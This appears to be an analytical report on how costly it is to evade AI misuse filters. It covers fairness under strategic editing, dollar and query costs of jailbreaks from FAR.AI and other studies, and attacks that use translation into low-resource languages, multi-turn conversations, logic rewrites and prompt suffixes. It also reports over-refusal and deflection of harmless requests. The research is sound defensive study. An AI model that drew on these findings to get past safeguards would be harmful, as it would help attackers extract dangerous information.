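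The error could matter to anyone who copied the formula. Suppose both thresholds are 50. The classifier blocks 80% of group 0, whose blocked members score 20 on average, and 40% of group 1, whose blocked members score 30 on average. The burdens are 24 and 8, so the gap is 16. The corrected formula gives 20 + 12 − 16 = 16, but the printed one gives −20 + 12 − 16 = −24. A classifier with a large gap against group 0 would therefore appear to satisfy a limit of zero.

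The parity result still holds, because *H* is zero when pass rates are equal, so the disputed term disappears. The experimental results probably hold too. Keswani and Celis report that every classifier meeting their constraint on the credit data had a negative gap, which only the corrected formula guarantees. Their formula for several features, which they used on the income data, has the correct sign.

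### What changes when attackers have a budget

Keswani and Celis define burden as the average cost of each person's best response, which never exceeds 1, the value of passing. In their proofs, however, they count the full cost of passing even for people who would give up. They must do the same in their experiments, because the gaps they report, 30 on the credit data and 2.23 on the income data, would be impossible under the written definition.

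Milli and colleagues explicitly define burden this way. They prefer this definition because it doesn't assume that people respond optimally, an assumption they doubt. Keswani and Celis also cite a philosophical argument by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who distinguish reversing one harmful decision from having the ongoing power to reverse such decisions. A person who never contests a rejection can still be worse off for lacking a practical way to do so.

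The outcome depends heavily on which attackers give up. The filter described earlier blocks 90% of harmful requests from each group. Suppose the blocked requests are spread evenly from 0 to 40 points short of passing in group 0 and from 0 to 10 in group 1, so the averages are still 20 and 5. The table shows what happens if each point takes one minute to make up, and every attacker will spend up to a fixed number of minutes on a request and tries only when that is enough.

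| Attacker's budget | Harmful requests that pass, group 0 | Harmful requests that pass, group 1 | Average time spent, group 0 | Average time spent, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 10% | 10% | 0 min | 0 min |
| 10 min | 32.5% | 100% | 1.1 min | 4.5 min |
| 20 min | 55% | 100% | 4.5 min | 4.5 min |
| 40 min | 100% | 100% | 18 min | 4.5 min |

With a budget of 10 minutes, group 1's attackers all succeed, while most of group 0's blocked requests stay blocked. Group 0's attackers spend less time on average because most of them give up, so measuring only time spent would make the filter seem less of a burden on group 0. With a budget of 20 minutes, both groups spend the same average time, but 45% of group 0's harmful requests still fail and none of group 1's do.

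Counting everyone's full evasion time avoids that mistake, but an average can still obscure the quickest attacks. Suppose group 1 needs four minutes to gain a point and all its blocked requests are exactly 5 points short. Each then takes 20 minutes to get through, and both groups' burdens are 18 minutes. In 10 minutes, an attacker can get a quarter of group 0's blocked requests through but none of group 1's. A company that wants to stop attackers needs to know what share of blocked requests can get through in a given time, which can't be determined from the pass rate or the burden.

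### How parity itself can break

In the budget table, the pass rates start out equal and then move apart as attackers begin to edit. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) found that a classifier trained for parity can even end up less equal than one trained only for accuracy, which they called a fairness reversal. This happens when the classifier achieved parity by selecting fewer people.

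An edit has the same effect as a lower threshold. If everyone can raise their score by 10 points, a threshold of 80 passes exactly those who started at 70 or above. The next table gives hypothetical pass rates for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group before anyone edits.

| Threshold | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| 70 | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
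| 60 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Suppose the most accurate threshold is 70. A designer who wants more equal pass rates raises it to 80, and the difference between groups falls from 20 percentage points to 5. Then people start editing, and each can raise their score by up to 10. The threshold of 80 now passes everyone who started at 70 or above, so the difference returns to 20 percentage points. The threshold of 70 would pass everyone who started at 60 or above, for a difference of 15, so it would now give more equal pass rates than the threshold chosen for equality.

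The higher threshold had narrowed the difference mainly by excluding members of the advantaged group who scored between 70 and 80. These people were now just below the threshold, so they could most easily get back above it by editing.

Estornell and colleagues prove that, for a single score, a stricter threshold always leads to a reversal at some budget. Under two further conditions, only a stricter threshold leads to a reversal. As scores rise, the chance that a person deserves to pass must cross its overall average only once, and the chance that a person belongs to the advantaged group must meet a similar condition. Training for parity tends to produce a stricter threshold when the advantaged group is overrepresented just above the most accurate threshold, because excluding those borderline people narrows the difference between the groups with little loss of accuracy.

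A later version, *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2023), extends the result to classifiers with many features, for two broad families of cost. It requires that the fair classifier pass only people whom the accurate one would also pass, and turn some of them away. The result holds whether parity is measured over everyone, only the deserving or only the undeserving. At very large budgets everyone passes and parity is perfect, so reversals occur only at intermediate budgets. They are most likely when the designer gives parity moderate weight in training, and unlikely when parity dominates.

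The experiments mostly follow this pattern. In 2021, Estornell and colleagues found that reversals were common on data about law students and about crime in different communities when classifiers used several features. Reversals were infrequent on data about reoffending, where the most predictive features were less closely tied to race. They were again common, but did not always occur, in the 2023 tests, which covered five datasets, four kinds of ordinary classifier and three methods of training for fairness.

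Two of the 2023 examples show the difference between narrowing the gap by passing fewer people and narrowing it by passing more. On the income data, the accurate classifier passed 63% of men and 45% of women. The fair one passed fewer of both, 42% and 39%, and a reversal followed. On the law-school data, the fair classifier lowered the pass rate of white students only from 64% to 62% but raised that of other students from 35% to 51%, and it remained the more equal of the two over a wide range of budgets. But reversals were common on law-school data in the 2021 tests, so the outcome depends on the classifier and its features as well as on the population.

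Suppose a company finds that harmful requests pass its misuse filter more often from one group than from another. It could equalise the rates by letting more harmful requests through from the second group, but it would presumably tighten the filter instead. Many of the newly blocked requests would come from the first group and fall just short of the threshold for passing, so a small edit would get them through. Tests with unedited requests would show equal pass rates, but attackers who reworded theirs would make the rates unequal again. The theorem guarantees only that some budget has this effect, and it assumes that everyone has the same budget and faces the same costs. These experiments cannot show whether real attackers' budgets fall in the harmful range.

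Estornell and colleagues also tested classifiers that use group membership directly, with people able to misstate their group at a cost. The difference between the groups changed abruptly at the budget that just covered this cost.

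## What a jailbreak costs, and how skill and money change the price

Most published tests of jailbreaks report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed under a stated method and number of attempts. This rate leaves out the time, skill and money the attempts took, so it doesn't measure cost. Suppose two people each get past a filter on 5% of their tries. One runs a script that sends a reworded prompt every second, and the other spends ten minutes writing each prompt by hand. On average, each success takes the second person 600 times as long.

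### From a success rate to a cost

If an attempt costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of earlier attempts, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average. The average cost of a success is therefore

*c* / *p*.

At $2 per attempt, a success costs an average of $40 if 5% of attempts succeed and $4 if 50% do. Lowering the success rate by 2.5 percentage points adds $40 to the average cost if the rate starts at 5%, but only 21 cents if it starts at 50%. Individual attackers may pay much more or less than the average. At a 5% success rate, 36% of attackers will still have no success after spending $40 on 20 attempts, and an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs to budget $118 for 59 attempts.

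Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, judge a defence by attackers' effort per success as well as by their success rate. They trained a small open model to consider where a conversation is heading before it replies. The average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks, which build up to a harmful request over several messages, fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. If each attempt cost the same as before, each success would cost about five times as much. The trained model still answered 93.3% of the harmless but sensitive requests in tests of over-refusal.

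Jailbreak attempts are often not independent. An attacker who learns from refusals does better on later attempts, but resending the same message to a filter that always gives it the same score never helps. A company may also suspend an account after a run of blocked requests, so the next attempt requires a new account as well as a query.

Some requests may never succeed. Suppose a method works half the time on 10% of requests and never on the rest. Its success rate on a single try is 5%, the same as if every request had a 5% chance. But trying each request up to 50 times would get 92% of them through if the chances were equal, and only 10% in the mixed case. In the mixed case, an attacker who tries each request up to ten times will make about 92 attempts per success, not the 20 that the formula gives, because nearly all the attempts go to requests that can't pass.

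A reusable jailbreak spreads the cost of finding it over every later use. If finding it costs *F* and using it costs *u*, the average cost over *n* uses is *F*/*n* + *u* per use. Anthropic's testers needed 100 hours to find the one strong attack on the newer filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested. If 1,000 people used that attack, the search time would average six minutes per person. Someone selling jailbreaks could charge each buyer a small fraction of the search cost and still make a profit.

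A jailbreak can be reused until the developer blocks it, which doesn't always happen. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unmodified on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so people who copied it didn't have to find one themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a system that would rate jailbreaks by their ease of use, their scope and the capability they give an attacker, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

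### Comparing attacks on the same number of queries

Researchers often allow different attacks different numbers of attempts, so a higher success rate may only reflect more attempts. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) retested 11 published attacks in *Fair ASR*, giving each the same budget of at most *B* queries to the target model per harmful request and stopping at the first success. They recorded the share of requests that succeeded within the budget and the average number of queries used, counting *B* for each request that failed.

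They budgeted queries instead of computing power because every attack of this kind has to query the target and anyone can count the queries, whereas outsiders can't measure the computation inside a closed model. Companies also ration queries through quotas and rate limits.

Which of two attacks worked better on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, depended on the number of queries. One attack uses another language model to revise the prompt after each failure, and the other sends random variations of the prompt. With five queries, the revising attack succeeded on 60.5% of requests and random variation on 43.5%. With 100 queries, random variation succeeded on 96% and the revising attack on 91.5%.

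The number of queries per success is the average number of queries divided by the success rate. With the budget of 100, random variation had the higher success rate on Llama but needed more queries per success, 28.5 compared with 17.7 for the revising attack. On GPT-4o, the figures were 118 and 32. The revising attack also requires paying for a model to write its prompts, which random variation does not. He and colleagues report calls to the attacker's own model separately, so readers can apply whatever prices an attacker would face.

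### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

The most direct attempt to measure the cost of evasion in dollars is FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests.

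Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for technical details with little legitimate use but did not state a purpose, and the other half were openly harmful. Automated graders counted an answer as a success only if it complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful information they were looking for. They did not check whether the information was correct.

FAR.AI catalogued more than 60 known jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. It tested 1,500 combinations, 1,000 drawn at random by the software and 500 specified by an experienced tester. Each combination was first tried on eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that met the same threshold again moved on to the full set of 72. FAR.AI made these decisions separately for each model and domain, so an attack could be dropped for chemistry but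 continue for cyber.

FAR.AI has two ways of putting a price on the result. One is the average spend, which divides the money spent on the search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The headline figures of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini appear to be averages of this kind. The other estimates what an attacker would pay to find a single universal jailbreak by going through the candidates in random order, screening each one cheaply and stopping at the first that holds up under a longer test:

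cost of first jailbreak ≈ price per query × candidates tried × queries per candidate.

The number of candidates tried includes a correction for near-duplicates, because ten successful attacks that are minor variations on one idea give the attacker fewer separate chances of finding something that works than ten based on different ideas.

| Model | Average spend per jailbreak found | Cost of first jailbreak, four domains without biology | Cost of first jailbreak, biology |
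|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102–206 | none found, over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307–581 | none found, over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found | none found, over $14,200 | none found, over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found | none found, over $14,200 | none found, over $14,200 |

FAR.AI says jailbreak costs differ more than a hundredfold between models, but that figure compares the average spend on weak models with a lower bound on the first-jailbreak cost for strong ones. If we compare first-jailbreak costs for all models, using each model's median domain, the strong models cost at least 87 times as much to jailbreak as Grok and at least 36 times as much as Gemini.

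The choice of measure also changes which domain looks weakest. For Grok, cyber is the cheapest domain to jailbreak by average spend ($24), but the most expensive of the four jailbroken domains by the cost of the first jailbreak ($206). One likely reason is that average spend counts every near-duplicate as another jailbreak.

### Biology and the limits of the bound

FAR.AI wrote at the launch that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain it tested, but its estimates for each domain include no universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok or Gemini. Filtering may explain this. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests with no jailbreak, Gemini's provider blocked at least 97% of them before the model answered, and Grok's blocked more than 80%. Gemini's provider blocked fewer than 3% of the requests in any other domain. Other defences can also be effective. OpenAI's provider-level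 checks stopped fewer than 3% of the chemistry requests sent to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model in chemistry.

Errors by the automated graders could also have hidden some biology jailbreaks. Staff checked the graders by labelling 600 answers by hand. The graders had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% required. The misses can't be spread evenly everywhere, because some attacks reached 75% on explosives even though the graders missed 27% of successes there. Still, the lack of a universal biology jailbreak for Grok and Gemini in the table is weaker evidence than it appears that none exists. Grader errors are less of a concern for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models,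 since staff found no real successes among 200 answers from earlier versions.

The $14,200 bound comes from a standard rule for events that never occur in a sample. If 1,500 randomly chosen candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 500 such candidates would work. An attacker would then have to try at least 500 on average, and FAR.AI converts a bound of this kind into dollars. FAR.AI reports the same figure wherever it found no jailbreak, so the figure can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol.

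The $14,200 figure is also a bound on an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 1 in 500 candidates worked, someone who tried only 50 would have about a 10% chance of finding one. The bound applies only to this toolkit. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which cost more to run but can work where fixed ones fail. A skilled attacker using them might find a jailbreak for less than the bound.

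These prices cover only the cost of queries, at the rates the model's provider charges. They leave out the attacker's time, the work of building the software and the cost of replacing suspended accounts, so an attacker without the toolkit could easily pay more than any of them. FAR.AI says the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

For some individual requests, an attacker needed no jailbreak technique. FAR.AI sent each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if any reply complied. Grok answered 15 of the 180 technical requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. An attacker who wanted one of those 15 answers would have paid for a few queries, which cost much less than a universal jailbreak.

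The leaderboard's first version predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against newer models. In November 2026 it was 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and every request equally vulnerable, a success on chemical weapons would take on average about 71 attempts against Astra and 18 against Gemini. These rates are for individual successes, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices for a method that works on most of a domain.

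### What expertise adds

FAR.AI's two sets of candidates allow a comparison between expert and random choice, with the same techniques available to both.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among expert-guided candidates | Candidates per jailbreak, random | Candidates per jailbreak, expert-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | 16 | 1.3 |
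| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | 56 | 2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | – | – |

Expert guidance raised the success rate 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. If testing a candidate costs the same whether an expert chose it or it was picked at random, an expert's search would be cheaper by the same factors. But someone choosing at random needs only about 16 candidates with Grok, so a modest amount of money can replace expertise. With Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither random search nor the expert's choices succeeded.

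The random candidates are an imperfect stand-in for a novice. A real novice would lack FAR.AI's software, but might copy a popular attack from a forum instead of choosing at random. One person specified all the expert-guided candidates in advance. An expert who could read the answers and refine the promising attacks would probably do better.

Attackers also save money by screening candidate jailbreaks before running the full confirmation test. FAR.AI estimated that, without screening, the cost of a first jailbreak in the median domain rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. Screening is simple and software can do it, so experts may not keep this advantage over novices for long.

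Tools that choose among known attacks could narrow the remaining gap between novices and experts. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested software that learns from a model's responses which attacks to use. It reached average success rates as high as 97% on 15 open models, but they barely tested closed ones. No novices took part, so the study doesn't show whether novices using the software would match experts. Novices may not need such software against the weakest safeguards. In FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain, so experts could do little better.

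Against stronger safeguards, the main expense may be an expert's time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labour would rise from about $17 to $700. Even $17 would add noticeably to Grok's $58, and $700 would far exceed it.

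The time also depended on what the attacker wanted, with biological misuse taking 5 hours and other harmful content 10 minutes. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently produces harmful, accurate information over the many exchanges that a harmful project needs. That is a higher standard than FAR.AI's, which does not test accuracy, so the hours and dollars can't be directly converted.

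The Institute eventually broke every system it tested. The talk mentions recent work on GPT-5, so these results are from models older than those on FAR.AI's leaderboard. They still give reason to doubt that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would hold out against skilled people with enough time. Davies also found that a model's general ability was only weakly related to how well it resisted jailbreaks, and credited improvements in resistance to engineering effort. A company that wants to make attacks more expensive therefore has to fund that engineering, and can't expect a more capable model to be harder to jailbreak by default.

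In public contests, success seems to be concentrated among relatively few people. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, about 1,260 each on average, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If everyone had sent the average number with that chance of success, almost everyone would have broken a model at least once. Only 1,179 people did, and they averaged 133 successes each, so the average success rate is a poor estimate of what a typical entrant achieved. Many of the others may have sent only a few messages, so the totals can't be used to separate skill from persistence.

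Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes over 19 contests since September 2024. Prize money shows what a company will spend to have people look for weaknesses, but not what a criminal would pay for a working attack. For some attackers, knowledge unrelated to hacking, such as native fluency in a language that the safeguards handle badly, may be as useful as money.

### Looser filters for verified users

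Making evasion harder also burdens honest users whose requests resemble harmful ones. Companies can relieve some of them by checking who they are. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026, lists access control as one of five current safeguards, along with filtering a model's training data, training it further to make it safer, monitoring its use and evaluating it before release. Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's looser settings for vetted users are both forms of access control. In effect, they set different filter thresholds for different groups, whereas Hu and colleagues assumed a single threshold for everyone.

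Separate thresholds for verified and unverified users can help when no single threshold works. In the earlier example where attackers value passing four times as much as honest users do, stopping every attacker takes a threshold of 0.90, which also blocks many harmless messages. If verified users face a threshold of 0.50, all their harmless messages pass without editing, and the 0.90 threshold still blocks unverified attackers. Unverified honest users are no better off.

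This works only if verification is much harder for attackers than for honest users. An application fee wouldn't achieve that, because the attacker in the example values each success more and can spread the fee over many requests. Checking a person's identity and employer is more promising, since a genuine biologist already has the evidence and an impostor has to fake it. But it can't stop an attacker who is a biologist or who takes over a biologist's account. Such an account may cost less than a jailbreak, which would make the verified tier the cheapest way in.

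Verification also favours people who run into the filter often. Suppose applying takes three hours and each wrongful block wastes 15 minutes. A toxicologist blocked 20 times a month makes up the time within the first month, while a student blocked once a month needs a year. Independent researchers, who have no institution to vouch for them, may be unable to apply, and would then keep losing time to the stricter filter.

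## Does the language of a request change how hard a model is to jailbreak?

A request's language still affects how often a model gives harmful help, but which languages work best for an attacker depends on the model, the attack and the subject of the request. The pattern was simpler in 2023, when models were worse at refusing harmful requests in languages with less text on the web.

### Translation as a jailbreak in 2023

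In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful instructions with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. GPT-4 complied with 1% of the instructions in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in isiZulu. At least one of four low-resource languages worked for 79% of the instructions. Machine translation into isiZulu did nearly as well as AIM, a popular jailbreak prompt that anyone could copy from a website, which succeeded on 56% of the instructions in English.

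Translation was also cheap. Google charged $0.02 per 1,000 characters, so translating a 100-character request and a 2,000-character reply would have cost about 4 cents. Trying all four languages would have cost about 17 cents, plus the cost of using GPT-4.

When a model did not refuse, its reply was not always useful to the attacker. GPT-4 rejected only 5% of the instructions in Hmong, but 67% of its replies were unclear. Sometimes it named the language or translated the message instead of answering, and sometimes it misread a word, taking a hacking "script" for the script of a play.

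Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 English requests into nine languages. They called a language low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to train language models. GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies to 0.6% of the requests in English and to an average of 15% in the low-resource languages Bengali, Kiswahili and Javanese. For GPT-4, the figures were 1% and 10%.

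Translation alone can't explain a much higher figure from this study, 83% harmful replies in Kiswahili for one version of GPT-3.5, though *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) cites it as evidence of how well translation alone once worked. With translation alone, the three low-resource languages averaged 14.9% and Bengali reached 28.3%, so Kiswahili can't have exceeded 16.5%. The higher figure fits a second test, in which Deng and colleagues added the AIM prompt, in English, to each translated request. With AIM, GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies to 72% of the requests even in English, so Kiswahili added only about 11 percentage points.

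### Single requests now mostly fail, but conversations succeed

Marx and Dunaiski tested seven newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They took requests from Deng and colleagues' collection and kept the 47 that Google Translate had translated unusually well. These requests mostly failed to get harmful replies when sent one at a time. DeepSeek was the only model to give harmful replies to more than 10% of requests in any language, with 17% in isiZulu and 13% in Kiswahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but language had no statistically significant effect on the share of harmful replies. With so few requests, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

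Multi-turn attacks were far more successful. Marx and Dunaiski used 55 conversations from a public collection of jailbreaks by human testers. In English, the share that ended in harmful help ranged from 53% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 84% for GPT-4o-mini. The English attacks had an advantage, because the testers wrote the conversations in English and the collection includes only those that had already worked against some model.

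The automated conversations followed a fixed script, whatever the model replied. Marx and Dunaiski then asked people to conduct the conversations themselves. Native speakers corrected the opening message and adapted later ones to the model's replies, using up to ten messages.

| Language | Success, automated script | Success, person conducting the conversation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
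| English | 72.7% | 88.0% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.6 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

Replacing automated scripts with people raised the success of English conversations by 15 points, more than in either isiXhosa or isiZulu, even though English needed no translation. This casts doubt on Marx and Dunaiski's conclusion that poor translation had been holding attackers back in those two languages. Much of the gain probably came from responding to what the model had said. The gap between English and isiZulu was also slightly wider with people (26 points) than with scripts (24 points).

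The two columns also cover different models. The automated figures match averages over all seven models, while human testers tried only GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and Grok. The human tests therefore left out the most resistant model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the two most vulnerable, which could have biased the differences in either direction. The testers also judged whether their own conversations had succeeded.

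Individual skill mattered at least as much as language. Success ranged from 29% to 79% among the three isiZulu speakers, and from 37% to 74% among the three isiXhosa speakers. Only one person tested Kiswahili, so its 1-point gain may reflect that person's approach. The samples were small, with 9 to 26 conversations per language in the breakdown by model.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

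A higher success rate in Bengali could mean that a model is less robust in Bengali, that the language makes every request harder to refuse, or that a few requests changed in translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes. They sent Deng and colleagues' 315 requests in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million replies. They analysed the replies with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In this study, the models correspond to students and the requests to exam questions, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer.

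For model *m*, request *q* and language *l*, the chance of a safe reply is

σ( *w*(*q*) × [ *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m*, *l*) − *D*(*q*) − *L*(*l*) − *G*(*q*, *l*) ] ),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| *R*(*m*) | The model's overall robustness |
| *V*(*m*, *l*) | How much more robust that model is in this language than in English |
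| *D*(*q*) | How hard the request is to refuse in English |
| *L*(*l*) | How much the language adds to the difficulty of every request, for every model |
| *G*(*q*, *l*) | Extra difficulty of this particular request in this language |
| *w*(*q*) | How sharply the request separates robust models from weak ones |

Suppose a model has a robustness of 1, and a request has a difficulty of 0 and a weight of 2. In English, where *V*, *L* and *G* are all zero, the chance of a safe reply is σ(2), or 88%. If the model is 0.2 less robust in Bengali and the language adds 0.3 to the difficulty, the chance falls to σ(1), or 73%. If this request also has a gap of 1 in Bengali, the chance falls to σ(−1), or 27%. A success rate would show only the total drop, not how much of it came from the model, the language or the request.

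The replies alone can't determine all these values. Adding 1 to the difficulty of Bengali and subtracting 1 from every request's Bengali gap would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore held the gaps close to zero for 40 requests, chosen because they behaved similarly across languages. They also assumed that most other gaps were small. This could fail if translation made a large share of requests harder to refuse. In a simulation where half the requests had gaps in the same direction, 60% of the 40 chosen requests had gaps, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. In a simulation closer to the real data, also with gaps in half the requests, the figure was 27%.

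Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. English was the least safe language for 22 of the configurations, and for 6 of the 16 models when each was counted once. DeepSeek's model and all four Grok models showed this pattern, and the Grok models gave harmful replies to 22% of the requests in English and 12% in Bengali. On a second collection of requests, English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, but these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than the first 22. Whether a model is least safe in English therefore depends partly on the requests.

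A request's language is a weak predictor of whether the reply will be safe. Given one safe reply and one unsafe one, a predictor using only the language of each request would pick out the safe one 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A predictor using only which model wrote each reply would be right 70% of the time, and the full statistical model 94%.

Low-resource languages still differ in two ways that could help an attacker. Excluding the 40 reference requests, and after allowing for each language's general effect, 44% of requests were harder to refuse in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder to refuse in Kiswahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. In low-resource languages, models also more often refused a request on one attempt and answered it on another. This makes repeated attempts more worthwhile, so two languages with the same success rate on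 a single attempt could have very different evasion costs.

### How much is translation to blame?

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the request-specific gaps, but the largest gaps included some mistranslations. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and in Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. A model that answers such a question may look unsafe in the statistics even though it hasn't helped anyone commit a crime.

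Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found problems with 11% of them. Some of the English originals were harmless questions, such as how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details online. An automated check classified 45 of the 315 requests as appearing mostly harmless. These flaws affect every study that uses Deng and colleagues' collection, including Marx and Dunaiski's.

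Accurate translations can also be less effective than the original. The native speakers examined 30 perfect translations with unusually large gaps and judged that 12 involved a cultural mismatch, such as a mention of the FBI or a US Social Security number. Such mismatches may plausibly explain some of the gaps, but 30 examples chosen for being extreme can't show how common the problem is.

### The weakest language changes with the attack

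*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) compares two attacks in ten languages. The logic attack rewrites a request as a formal logical expression and presents it as an exercise in semantics. The prompt attack adds rules against refusing and a string of text that the attack's designers tuned to make GPT-4o comply. For five of the languages, the table shows the share of 200 requests that drew unsafe replies.

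| Model and attack | English | Chinese | Turkish | Bengali | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no attack | 4% | 5.5% | 6% | 8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o, logic attack | 61% | 61.5% | 54% | 63% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, prompt attack | 15% | 32.5% | 5% | 82% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no attack | 6% | 4% | 5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, logic attack | 6% | 6% | 16% | 8.5% | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt attack | 0% | 45% | 44% | 13% | 47.5% |

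The prompt attack on GPT-4o succeeded 82% of the time in Bengali, compared with 15% in English. The logic attack on the same model did only 2 points better in Bengali than in English. Bengali was not especially useful against Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt attack worked on that model about as well in Chinese, which has plenty of training data, as in Kiswahili, which has little.

The old pattern persisted in smaller open models when requests came without an attack. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 6% of requests in English and 54% in Bengali. The prompt attack reversed the order, raising the rate to 94.5% in English and 72.5% in Bengali. Atil and colleagues suggest that a complicated attack works only if the model can understand it, and that models understand high-resource languages better. They did not count irrelevant or nonsensical replies as unsafe, so a low rate may reflect such replies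 rather than refusals.

### Replies that miss the point

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 16 models in English and several African languages, and sorted the replies into harmful help, refusals and "deflections", which neither refuse nor answer the request. On average, the models gave harmful help 15.8% of the time in English and 17.2% in six African languages. Refusals fell from 78% to 63%, and deflections rose from 6% to 20%. Switching from English therefore mostly replaced refusals with replies that were useless to the attacker.

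The success rates are similar overall but differ by type of request. The next table shows averages across the nine models for which Akinode and colleagues published results by type.

| Requests | Harmful help, English | Harmful help, African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard requests, translated faithfully | 6% | 15% |
| The same requests, adapted to African settings | 17% | 20% |
| New requests about African settings | 22% | 20% |

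A large language gap remains for the standard requests. It is widest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave harmful help with 2% of these requests in English and 58% in Yorùbá. For GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the figures were 1% and 8%.

Adapting a request to an African setting made it more likely to succeed, even in English. GPT-4o helped with 3% of the standard English requests and 23% of the adapted ones. An attacker who knows local institutions may therefore have an advantage even when writing in English. But the adapted requests were also more detailed than the originals, so the setting may not explain the whole increase. The new requests show no gap partly because of how Akinode and colleagues chose them. People wrote them in English, and the researchers dropped any that GPT-5.2 easily refused.

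Deflection also affects honest users. Akinode and colleagues sent harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as how to get an edge in online exams rather than how to cheat in them. Eight models properly answered an average of 40% of these in English and 33% in six African languages. They refused less often in the African languages (40% compared with 48% in English) but deflected more than twice as often (28% compared with 13%). Counting only refusals would therefore make speakers of these languages look better served. Only those who also know English can get round the problem by asking again in English.

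Mixing English into a request reduced deflection, presumably because the models understood more of it. Harmful help also became slightly to moderately less common on average for all six models with results, so better understanding led at least partly to more refusals.

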